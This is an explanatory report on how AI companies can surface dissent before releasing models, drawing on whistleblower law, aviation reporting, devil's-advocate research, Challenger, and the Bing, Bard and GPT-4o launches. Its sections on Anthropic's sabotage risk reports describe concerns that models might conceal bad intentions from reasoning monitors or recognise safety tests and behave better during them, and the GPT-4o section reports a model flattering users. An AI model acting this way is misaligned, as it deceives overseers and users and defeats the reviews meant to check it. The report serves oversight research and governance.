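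In the European Union, people can report breaches of the AI Act directly to the regulator, the EU's AI Office, through an online tool it opened in November 2025. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who can use it. They can submit documents anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). Reports to the AI Office must still concern a suspected breach, so the tool too is a poor way to argue that a lawful release is a mistake.

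The United States has no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and it was still pending in August 2026. The bill would protect employees who report AI security vulnerabilities and violations to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. Legisletter's *S. 1792* describes the main remedies as reinstatement and double back pay. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) think the bill does most of what it should, but they found that it could leave out outside evaluators and employees who report violations of state AI laws.

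For now, an American employee who reports only inside the company can have less protection than one who also goes to the government. The Supreme Court has held that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, protects whistleblowers from retaliation only if they have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). AIWI therefore advises employees to consult an independent lawyer before they raise a serious concern internally. This is good advice, but a company that wants early warnings should worry that its employees have good reason to see a lawyer first.

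### How companies treat the reports they receive

*Effects of Anonymous Whistle-Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats* (James Hunton and Jacob Rose, 2011) tested how experienced audit committee members, the directors who oversee a company's accounts, respond to an allegation of wrongdoing. When the allegation was anonymous, the directors found it less credible and devoted fewer resources to investigating it. They also responded less vigorously when it threatened their own reputations.

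This study deserves very little weight, even though it fits the worry about anonymous dissent almost perfectly. In 2014, Bentley University concluded that Hunton had fabricated data in two other papers, and journals have since retracted more than 30 of his articles. It is plausible that directors distrust anonymous allegations, but the claim needs other evidence.

According to NAVEX's yearly figures from the early 2020s, its customers substantiated roughly half of the named reports they investigated and a little over a third of the anonymous ones. Investigators may fail to confirm a true anonymous report because they can't question the reporter properly, or because they try less hard, so the difference doesn't show that anonymous reporters are less truthful.

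If investigators confirmed 50 percent of named reports and 36 percent of anonymous ones, anonymity would need to increase the number of reports by at least 40 percent to produce more confirmed ones. It could easily do that where employees are frightened. But a large share of NAVEX's cases concern workplace conduct, such as harassment, which investigators have long experience with. They may do worse with a disputed test of a model's hacking ability.

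Receiving many reports is probably a good sign. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) used NAVEX records from US public companies and found that those with more internal reports later had fewer lawsuits and paid less in settlements. In a 2018 *Harvard Business Review* article on the research, they wrote that a one-standard-deviation increase in use of the system was associated with 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4 percent lower settlements over three years. Companies that welcome reports may be better run in other ways, so the reporting line itself may not have caused the difference. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a year without reports is a good sign.

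The risk to reporters is harder to measure. AIWI cites SEC figures in which 75 percent of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported internally, compared with 95 percent of those who suffered retaliation. The first figure covers only successful cases, so the two figures don't describe the same population. If they did, people who reported internally first would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation, since (0.95/0.75) ÷ (0.05/0.25) is about 6.3, but the true ratio could be quite different. A higher risk for internal reporters makes sense, because a company can't easily punish someone if it doesn't know about the report or who made it.

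### The confidential alternative from aviation

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake. They reported it to the airline, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting program the next year. Pilots had reason not to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which doesn't license pilots or run an airline, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) still works in much the same way.

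A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what happened, with their name and telephone number on a separate strip. Analysts with long experience in aviation read the report and can call the reporter to ask what they saw, what they assumed and what else was going on. When the analysts have what they need, NASA returns the strip as proof that the person filed a report and keeps no record of the name. It then removes other identifying details and adds the report to a public database. If a hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it, but can't order anyone to act.

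If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and files a report within ten days, the FAA will also generally waive the penalty, even if it learns of the violation from another source. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and NASA doesn't keep reports of crimes or accidents confidential.

An AI company could easily appoint a trusted outsider, perhaps one of the evaluators now working inside the labs, to receive objections from employees who give their names. The outsider would confirm that the employee had worked on the relevant tests, ask for evidence and agree on a wording that doesn't identify them. Executives might read, for example, that someone with direct knowledge of the cyber trials had reported a specific fault and that the outsider had checked the logs. This would be much more persuasive than an unsigned comment. It would also work better for judgment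 calls than a misconduct hotline does, because the outsider can ask why an employee vaguely worries that a trial was too short.

Anonymity can be harder to protect in an AI company than in aviation. Hundreds of thousands of people can report aviation safety problems to NASA, so removing a name and a flight number usually hides the author. When only three people ran a test, hiding the author may mean removing the facts that make the objection convincing. The outsider handling the report should then explain this to the employee and let them choose between a vaguer report and a greater risk of exposure.

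The other difference is how soon someone must read the report. NASA collects most reports to help the industry avoid the next accident, so a report is still useful if an analyst reads it next week, but an objection to Thursday's launch needs to be read before Thursday. Under OpenAI's 30-day update or SB 53's monthly one, a model could be released before the reporter hears anything of substance. A company should therefore let its outsider mark a report as relevant to a pending release, call the reporter the same day, and require the executives to respond before the launch.

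The company could also copy the FAA's waiver by promising in advance that an honest mistake won't count against anyone who reports it promptly. A tester who discovers just before a launch that they misconfigured their own trial has a strong reason to keep quiet, and may be the only person who knows. With that promise in place, the company may hear about the faulty trial while it can still rerun it.

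## Appointing someone to argue against the release

Surveys and reporting lines work only if employees with doubts decide to express them. A company can instead make objecting part of someone's job, so executives hear a case against the release even when nobody volunteers one.

A devil's advocate criticizes the proposed plan and doesn't have to suggest an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, a second person or team starts from opposite assumptions and argues for a rival plan. If the launch team assumes that its filters will stop most attackers, the rival team might assume that attackers will get past them within a week, and propose releasing the model only to vetted customers. A standing review team looks for faults in every proposal but may conclude that one is sound. Its members give their real opinions, so they aren't designated dissenters in the strict sense, even though the company pays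 them to find objections.

### Experiments with appointed critics

In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) had small groups of MBA students analyze a business case and recommend a strategy. In the devil's advocacy groups, half the members wrote recommendations and the second half criticized them, repeating this until both halves could accept the result. In the dialectical inquiry groups, the second half wrote a counterplan based on contrary assumptions instead of a critique, and the two halves then debated. The remaining groups discussed the case together and tried to reach consensus.

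Both kinds of structured conflict produced better recommendations and better underlying assumptions than consensus did. Dialectical inquiry was best at bringing out sound assumptions. But the consensus groups were happier with their decision and more eager to work together again. Connolly and colleagues found the same mismatch with anonymous criticism, where the most satisfied groups were among the least productive.

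*Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (Schwenk, 1990) combined the results of experiments of this kind. Many of them compared these methods with giving the decision-maker one expert's report that nobody challenged, which resembles an executive reading a launch recommendation. Devil's advocacy led to better decisions than the unchallenged report, but dialectical inquiry did not reliably do so, perhaps because weighing two complete plans gives people more to keep in mind.

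So an appointed critic seems better than no critic. These experiments don't show whether an appointed critic is as good as someone who really objects.

In *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, and her colleagues compared groups containing an authentic dissenter with groups containing a devil's advocate. Some groups didn't know what their advocate really thought, some knew that the advocate privately disagreed with the assigned position, and some knew that the advocate privately agreed with it. Groups with an authentic dissenter came up with more and better solutions than all three kinds of group with an advocate.

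Assigning the role seems to have weakened the effect of the dissent even when the advocate privately agreed with the assigned position and the group knew it. If this result is right, a company can't fix the problem just by appointing someone who sincerely opposes the release. However, the study measured ideas in short laboratory discussions, and a group with more ideas doesn't necessarily make a better decision.

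*Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) studied people with more experience of organizations, recruiting 201 employees and managers. Each person first chose between alternatives alone. The researchers then formed groups of three in which either all three members had made the same choice or one had disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind used devil's advocacy. The researchers looked at which further information the groups asked for, since groups tend to seek information that supports what they already prefer.

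Real disagreement within the group prevented this bias more effectively than devil's advocacy did. A release panel could apply this result with little effort. If every member privately favors launching before the meeting, the company can add someone who doesn't, and it can often find that person by surveying the testers.

### Why an assigned objection may persuade less

When a tester objects to a release despite strong reasons to keep quiet, the objection is itself evidence, because the tester probably wouldn't have spoken without seeing something worrying. An appointed devil's advocate would object to any model, safe or dangerous, so executives can learn only from the advocate's arguments. It is reasonable for them to discount the fact that the advocate objected, but they may discount the arguments too.

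The role also makes a real exchange difficult. Colleagues have a reason to answer a sincere objector well, because a good answer can change that person's mind. An appointed advocate has to keep objecting however good the answer is, so colleagues may just wait for the advocate to finish.

Role-played dissent may even strengthen people's original view. In a companion paper, *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* (2001), Nemeth and colleagues found that people who had faced a devil's advocate tended to think of more arguments for what they already believed, while those who had faced an authentic dissenter thought more about both sides. An executive who has spent half an hour rebutting an advocate may become more confident about a launch without gaining much new reason for that confidence.

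The best reply is that these experiments compare the advocate with a dissenter who speaks up, whereas in a company the alternative to an appointed critic is often silence. An appointment protects the speaker, because it is hard to call an employee disloyal for doing an assigned job. It also gives permission to employees who think it is out of place to criticize the boss's plan in a meeting.

In the earlier example with invented numbers, a named witness spoke up with probability 0.1 and had an overall probability of success of 0.06. Suppose an appointed critic always speaks, but finds the same problem only half the time and then persuades the manager only 20 percent of the time. The critic succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, more often than the witness. But if the company were less frightening and the witness spoke up with probability 0.3, the witness would succeed with probability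 0.18, more often than the critic. An appointed critic is therefore most valuable where people are afraid to speak, but having one doesn't justify leaving them afraid.

A tester who is nervous about objecting can also tell the critic about a faulty trial, and the critic can check the logs and present the fault as part of the assigned case. The executives then don't need to know that any tester objected. Their tendency to discount arguments the critic was assigned to make matters much less in this case, because the fault is in the logs whatever the critic privately thinks of the launch.

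### The review unit in Israeli military intelligence

In October 1973, Egypt and Syria surprised Israel with a joint attack. Israeli military intelligence had seen many signs of it but interpreted them in light of a fixed belief that Egypt wasn't ready to go to war. After the war, military intelligence set up a small review department to challenge its own assessments. People often call it *Ipcha Mistabra*, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely".

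Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the directorate's research division, described the unit in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007). Experienced officers whom the analysts respected wrote papers arguing against the prevailing assessments. They also examined unlikely but dangerous changes that nobody else was studying. Their papers went straight to the head of military intelligence and to the major decision-makers, so the analysts they criticized could not hold them back.

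This is close to an ideal design, but it did not prevent Hamas from surprising Israel with its attack from Gaza on October 7, 2023. Israeli press reports say the head of the unit warned senior officers more than once in the preceding weeks, challenging the accepted view that Hamas did not want a major fight. The papers are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether they described anything like the actual attack or only a greater risk of conflict, and can't credit the unit with predicting it.

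A sincere dissenter also failed to persuade officers. *The New York Times* reported in late 2023 that a veteran intelligence analyst had warned in July that a Hamas exercise closely matched a captured plan for invading Israel. A colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary, and the analyst objected again in writing. The analyst was sincere and knew the subject in detail, so the weakness of role-play can't fully explain the failure in 2023. Officers who were confident in their view of Hamas discounted both assigned and sincere dissent.

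Judging the unit by its most famous failure would be unfair, because any assessments it improved over the previous 50 years mostly remain secret. But the case shows that a skilled, independent critic with direct access to top leaders can still fail to persuade them. AI companies have copied parts of this design.

### Anthropic's reviewers in 2025

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team reviews the company's evidence about dangerous capabilities and safeguards. In a talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, the team's leader called it a "second line of defense" that looks for flaws in the work of the people who run the tests and build the safeguards. The team also does its own research, including deliberately creating models that misbehave, so it has practical experience of how safety tests can fail.

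In 2025, Anthropic tried a fuller review. Four of its staff wrote a report arguing that there was very little risk of its model Claude Opus 4 committing sabotage, meaning harmful actions, taken on its own initiative, that contribute to a later catastrophe. The stress-testing team and METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each wrote a critique. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) presents the conclusions and links to both critiques.

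The internal team had the same information as the report's authors, checked the facts and repeated parts of the analysis independently. It disputed some of the framing but accepted the conclusion, according to Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. METR accepted the conclusion too, but METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) sets out several significant objections:

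- The authors argued that Opus 4 couldn't hide bad intentions on complex tasks without revealing them in its written reasoning. METR thought the model might learn to misbehave almost by instinct, without writing anything incriminating.
- The model might also recognize a safety test without saying so, and behave better during it.
- The authors hadn't explained how they judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as corrupting the data used to train later models.

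An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones. Some of these are new, so it omits at least 11 of the original issues. METR noted that Anthropic's published report addressed many of the issues METR had raised.

The most important change came from a question about training. If a company penalizes a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down, which makes monitoring its reasoning less useful. Anthropic first told METR that it had put only negligible pressure of this kind on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic (2025) acknowledged "internal miscommunications" about this that became clear only because of METR's questions.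 Anthropic had already moved away from the practice in newer models, and said that working with METR had helped speed up some of its changes.

METR's review is some of the best public evidence that an appointed reviewer can change what an AI company does. METR asked Anthropic a factual question that the company couldn't answer correctly without checking, and the answer affected how Anthropic trained later models. METR didn't have to win an argument about whether Opus 4 was dangerous. Anthropic's internal reviewers could see the same materials, but an outsider can't rely on the assumptions that employees share.

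However, neither critique could have affected the release of Opus 4, which Anthropic had launched in May. METR began its official review on August 20 and published it on October 28. Both reviewers accepted the main conclusion, so no one has yet seen what happens when they reject it. The authors did not endorse every concern and chose to publish with some disagreements unresolved.

METR's access was good but uneven. It read the unredacted report and a draft of the internal critique, so insiders' doubts reached someone outside the company. It also asked to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers to its questions, to check whether their answers would match. Anthropic appealed for volunteers and let METR contact staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. That employee's account broadly agreed with the company's, though one interview is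 a very small check on a company with many teams.

### Reviews in 2026

METR's next review covered Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The review started on February 11, 2026, and METR sent Anthropic a draft two weeks later. After Anthropic revised the report, METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones.

The main disagreement remained. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR argues that the model may have recognized Anthropic's safety tests as artificial, and points to misbehavior that the tests had missed. METR also wanted better evidence about the limits of the model's abilities than Anthropic's staff survey provided. Anthropic privately told METR that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological problems and had probably made the model look more capable than it was. This made METR slightly less worried about that result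 but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. This seriously limits how useful such reviews are for deciding whether to launch a model, because a reviewer working before the release would not have that evidence and might reach a less reassuring conclusion from the same report.

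The problem was greater in METR's review of Anthropic's claims about automated research, published in May. METR (2026) criticized the employee survey and wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had only the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion largely because of evidence that appeared after the release. Anthropic had argued mainly against full automation, but METR objected that AI could greatly speed up AI research without fully automating it, for example if models ran all the experiments while people chose the direction.

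Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication of both 2026 reviews. It did not use the veto, and METR said Anthropic's control was mainly meant to protect sensitive information. METR reworded one minor issue in the March review for that reason. But a critic who needs the company's permission to publish may soften a sentence without being asked, so it is good that METR wants to limit the company's power to redactions. METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers several companies, under agreements that gave those companies no right to approve it.

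Access also varies between companies. *Lessons from External Review of a Frontier AI Safety Case* describes only limited contact between Google DeepMind and the team that reviewed one of its safety cases. The company clarified the main claim before the project and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Reviewers with so little contact can find gaps in the logic, but they have little chance of discovering that a stated fact is wrong, which METR managed to do in 2025.

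### Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers

Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) has sensible criteria for choosing outside reviewers. They must understand how tests of dangerous capabilities can mislead, and have incentives to be candid. Their organization can't have a financial stake in the company. The people doing the review, and their superiors, can't have such a stake or a close personal relationship with anyone at the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) must approve the choice, so executives can't choose a friendly critic on their own.

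Anthropic also asks reviewers to publish their disagreements with its key claims and their opinion of its redactions. They may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. A general veto like the one in the 2026 reviews would conflict with this rule, and Anthropic should leave it out of future agreements.

The rules on when a review must happen are weaker. Anthropic must commission one only if a Risk Report covers a model that the company believes could replace its entire research staff or dramatically accelerate AI progress, and the public version of the report leaves out important information. The LTBT can request a review in other cases. The reviews of Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 went beyond this minimum, since Anthropic didn't think either model was that capable. A company under more commercial pressure might do only what its policy requires.

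Reviewers may also receive the report up to a week after the board and the LTBT do, and then have 30 days to comment. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) have already approved it. Anthropic says it will try to work toward finishing outside reviews before the board and the LTBT review the report, and may later require this. That would help, but criticism would be most useful before the two executives decide.

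### Paul Christiano's seat at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano to its Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a release. Christiano helped develop the technique of training AI models from human feedback and led a safety team at OpenAI until 2021. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control. In 2023, he publicly estimated a 22 percent chance of an AI takeover.

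Christiano's criticisms are sincere, and OpenAI knew his views when it chose him. If he objects to a release, his colleagues can't dismiss the objection as playing a role. His support for a release should also reassure them more than support from someone who has never worried about AI. His reputation doesn't depend on OpenAI, so he can risk being unpopular there.

The appointment has limits because he is one member of a committee and depends on what the company's staff tell it. He may be able to question a cyberattack trial expertly, but he can't object that it was cut short unless he learns that it was. OpenAI decided to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra in the month he joined, but the reported reason was that researchers had raised concerns.

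A company can also come to treat a sincere critic's objections as a formality. George Ball, a senior American diplomat in the 1960s, opposed the escalation of the Vietnam War. James Thomson, who had worked in the same government, wrote in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968) that Ball's colleagues made him their in-house devil's advocate. They listened politely, felt they had given his side a fair hearing, and escalated the war. If OpenAI's executives start to treat Christiano's warnings as just what he always says, his sincerity won't help much. The committee could reduce this danger by asking him what evidence would change his mind about a particular release, and then getting that evidence.

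### Setting up the role

For most AI companies, a small review team that is free to support a release is better than a devil's advocate who must oppose it. If the team approves some releases, executives learn something when it objects to one. The team should still write down the strongest case against every release, including those it supports, so that someone has looked for it.

Two or three people are better than one because they can cover different subjects, such as biology and cybersecurity, and are harder to isolate or wear down. A permanent team learns where the company's tests usually go wrong, and the people it reviews come to respect it, as analysts did in Israel. But it can also become predictable or too friendly with them. A reasonable compromise is to keep a permanent core and add a tester from another project for each launch, preferably one who has doubts about the model. The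 team's managers shouldn't be responsible for the launch date, and they should judge its members on whether their objections were sound, even if the company overruled them.

A polished report can't reveal a mistake that its authors share, so the reviewers need the raw test results, the draft safety report before anyone has shortened it, and permission to talk to testers without a manager present. METR's experience in 2025 suggests that the reviewers should also be able to ask follow-up questions and get answers from someone who has checked.

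They also need time. METR took two weeks to send Anthropic a draft in the February 2026 review, and 19 days to send a list of disagreements in the review that began in March. An internal team knows the company's systems and may be faster, but a review that starts two days before launch will mostly find minor errors. The team should start while staff are using the model internally, and update its case as the final results arrive.

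Finally, the executives should have to answer the written case before they approve the release. Otherwise, they can acknowledge it without addressing its arguments and launch as planned.

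## Requiring sign-off from testers and safety reviewers

A sign-off requirement makes it harder for an executive to launch a model over critics' objections, because the release has to wait until certain people approve it. Without one, the executive can answer a critic's written case in a page and launch anyway. With one, a tester whose approval is required can hold up the release by withholding a signature, without having to persuade anyone that the model isn't ready.

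Sign-offs have sometimes worked, but companies have also launched products without asking the people who should have signed, and managers have overturned a refusal within an evening. Whether a sign-off requirement works depends heavily on procedural rules that can seem minor.

### What makes a signature worth something

A tester who ran a model's biology trials knows more about them than a vice president does, but may find it hard to refuse a vice president who wants to release the model. One solution is for the tester to sign a narrow statement of fact, for example that the trials ran as planned and the report describes the results correctly. Most people find it easier to refuse to sign a false statement than to veto a launch. A senior reviewer then signs the judgment that the model is safe enough.

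The company also has to decide how many refusals stop a release. Suppose five reviewers decide independently, and each mistakenly refuses a safe model 10 percent of the time and refuses a dangerous one 50 percent of the time if they can see the fault.

| Refusals needed to block the launch | Safe models blocked | Dangerous models blocked, if all five can see the fault | Dangerous models blocked, if only one can see it |
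|---|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 97% | 67% |
| Two | 8% | 81% | 20% |

Requiring two refusals to block a release seems a reasonable compromise when every reviewer can see the fault, but it is a bad rule when each reviewer covers a different subject. A biology reviewer who finds a fault would then need a cybersecurity reviewer to refuse as well, and that colleague would do so only by mistake. A specialist should be able to block a release alone, at least on their own subject. This will produce more false alarms, so the company needs a quick way to check a refusal and lift it if it was wrong.

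Signers should also know what evidence they are approving. For models that reach a danger threshold, OpenAI asks for a report that matches each way the model could cause severe harm with the safeguards against it, gives evidence that those safeguards work, estimates the remaining risk and lists notable limitations. A tester's complaint that a trial was too short would belong among the limitations. Employees can also request a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, except for some highly sensitive material. If the summary arrives before the launch, a tester could check whether it includes a particular finding.

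Some reviewers won't reply by the deadline. If the company counts silence as approval, executives can't tell a reviewer who agrees from one who is on vacation or too nervous to answer. Launch teams also have an incentive to send reports when reviewers are less likely to read them, such as on a Friday evening. The company should treat silence as a lack of approval and give every signer a deputy so that one absence doesn't delay a launch.

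How much a refusal to sign off matters depends largely on who can overrule it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes all final launch decisions. Leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". A decent reason for this rule is that a company may have to act in an emergency before the group can meet. But the rule also allows a chief executive to launch a model while the group is still arguing about it. Only the board can reverse the chief executive's decision.

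The burden of proof may matter even more. Suppose that launching a faulty model would do 50 times as much harm as a week's delay, and that a week is long enough to fix the fault. If the probability of a fault is *p*, the expected harm of launching now is 50*p* times the harm of waiting, so waiting is better whenever *p* is above 1/50, or 2 percent. A tester who puts the chance at 10 percent has a strong case for delay, because the expected harm of launching is five times the harm of waiting. But if the executives ask the tester to prove that the model is faulty, and take this to mean more likely than not, they will launch. They would make the same mistake at any probability between 2 and 50 percent.

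Under OpenAI's framework, the burden of proof depends on whether the company has decided that a model has reached the "High" capability level. Once it has, the company must show that its safeguards are sufficient before it can release the model. Before that decision, if the automated tests stay below their thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) may conclude that the model hasn't reached "High" and recommend nothing further. Going ahead is then the default, and a tester who suspects that the tests missed something has to make the case against it.

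### The night before Challenger

On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, learned that NASA planned to launch Challenger the next morning in freezing weather. They feared that the rubber O-rings in the boosters' joints would seal too slowly in the cold. On a conference call that evening, Thiokol recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown.

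NASA's managers attacked the recommendation. One said he was appalled by it but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes to talk privately, and they talked for about half an hour.

Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, again argued for a delay, without success. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, then told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend the launch, and the engineers had no vote. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

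Boisjoly told the presidential commission investigating the disaster that the engineers had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the launch was unsafe, the reverse of a normal review. Lund testified that they had tried and failed to prove the boosters wouldn't work.

They couldn't prove it with the charts they had. The engineers had looked mainly at flights with O-ring damage, which included a launch at 75°F as well as the coldest one, so temperature didn't seem to explain much. When the commission added the flights without damage, it found damage on all four launches at 63°F or below and on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is C(7,4)/C(24,4) = 35/10,626, or about 1 in 300. This slightly overstates the evidence, because the cutoff between cold and warm was chosen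 after the data were known, but the evidence was still ample reason to wait for a warmer day.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that most people were following the usual rules the night before the launch, and disputes the popular story that managers knowingly gambled with the astronauts' lives. NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to accept O-ring damage on earlier flights, and engineers were expected to support their concerns with numbers when they had mostly judgment to offer. Vaughan's account should worry an AI company more than the popular story does, because it implies that hiring conscientious managers wouldn't be enough to prevent a similar failure.

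Because Thiokol's approval was required, NASA's managers also knew exactly whose minds they had to change. Thiokol depended on NASA for business, and Thiokol's managers could overrule their engineers in private. The most senior NASA officials responsible for the launch never learned that Thiokol had first recommended against it. If a reviewer at an AI company first refuses to approve a release and later approves it, the person who decides on the release should see both answers and the reason for the change.

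### Bing and the review that came too late

In late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that used an early form of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. A joint Microsoft and OpenAI panel, the Deployment Safety Board, should have approved the test beforehand but had not reviewed it. When Daniel Kokotajlo described the episode to *The New York Times* in 2024, Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4. The company later confirmed that the test had used the model and said the panel had approved it afterward.

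In this case, the reviewers never had a chance to object. The journalist Keach Hagey reports in *The Optimist* (2025) that OpenAI's independent directors found out what had happened when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Neither Sam Altman, the chief executive, nor Greg Brockman, the president, had mentioned it during the meeting. According to Hagey, Altman had also told the directors that the panel had approved three additions to GPT-4. When Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents, she found that the panel had approved only one.

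Hagey writes that the following year Altman told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo didn't need the panel's review. Murati asked the company's top lawyer, who said he hadn't told Altman that. These accounts come largely from people who fell out with Altman, but Microsoft's confirmation supports the central claim about India.

The test may well have produced evidence useful to a reviewer. In November 2022, a user in India complained on Microsoft's public support forum that the Bing chatbot was misbehaving. Microsoft launched the chatbot more widely in February 2023, and within ten days it had to limit the length of conversations because long ones led to hostile and bizarre replies.

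This failure is easier to prevent than most. The software that deploys a model to the company's or a partner's servers should block deployment until every required approval is on record. Then nobody has to rely on an executive's memory of what the panel approved, and directors can check the record without waiting for someone to tell them.

### Bard and the missing recommendation

Google was under pressure to catch up with ChatGPT as it prepared to launch its chatbot Bard in March 2023. Employees who tried Bard before launch found that it gave dangerous advice, including plane-landing instructions that would have led to a crash. Davey Alba and Julia Love of Bloomberg reported that in February one employee posted an internal message, seen by nearly 7,000 people, asking the company not to launch.

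Members of Google's responsible AI team said in a risk evaluation that Bard wasn't ready and could cause harm. According to Bloomberg, Jen Gennai, who led the team, overruled them. Nico Grant and Karen Weise of *The New York Times* reported that two reviewers had recommended against the launch, and that Gennai removed the recommendation from their document and played down the risks.

Gennai gave the *Times* a different account. She said the reviewers weren't meant to say whether Bard should go ahead, because it was an experiment, and that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and listed more risks. In a statement to Bloomberg, she said the decision had not been hers alone, because she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with extra guardrails and disclaimers.

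Both accounts could be largely true. Gennai may have sent the leaders a longer list of risks but removed the reviewers' recommendation against launching. An executive can read "the model sometimes gives unsafe medical advice" and think that every chatbot does. "We recommend against launch" is much harder to misread. A reviewer's conclusion should therefore reach the decision-maker in the reviewer's own words, even if a manager attaches a disagreement.

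Calling the launch an experiment also changed what the reviewers were allowed to decide. A limited release may well deserve a lower standard than a full one, but members of the public would still be using Bard. Google could have asked its reviewers whether Bard was safe enough for an experiment, and they might have answered differently.

### GPT-4o and the testers' hunch

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI started to withdraw it four days later.

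In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had done well in automated tests and that the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some expert testers had said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI said that nobody had explicitly flagged the actual problem, flattery, in its hands-on tests, and it had no launch test that measured it. The users' approval was also poor evidence that nothing was wrong, since most people enjoy some flattery. A tester with a vague sense that something is off may be noticing a fault that the company hasn't yet learned to measure.

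As a result, OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as possible reasons to block a launch, even if it couldn't measure them well and the user trials looked good. Someone would have to explicitly approve a model's behavior before each launch. OpenAI also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try new versions early.

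This is one of the clearest cases of an AI company publicly admitting that it had put the burden of proof in the wrong place. But the promise came after users had complained, so the testers' objection didn't change the release. The reform also leaves open how strong a hunch must be to block a launch. If any unease is enough, OpenAI will release very little, and if testers have to explain their unease fully, the new rule will work much like the old one.

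### The advisers and ChatGPT's adult mode

In October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would let verified adults have sexually explicit conversations. OpenAI planned to launch this "adult mode" in December and then postponed it to early 2026.

In January, OpenAI briefed its council on wellbeing and AI about the planned erotic mode. The company had chosen the council's eight members, who were researchers and other experts. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that all eight opposed the plan, warning that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to access the mode. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* describes a unanimous vote, while Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* describes a unanimous warning. In either case, the council could only advise, and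 OpenAI continued the work.

Inside the company, Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy, also raised concerns about the plan and lost her job soon after, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman claims ChatGPT's adult mode will be able to safely relax*. OpenAI says her dismissal had nothing to do with her objections.

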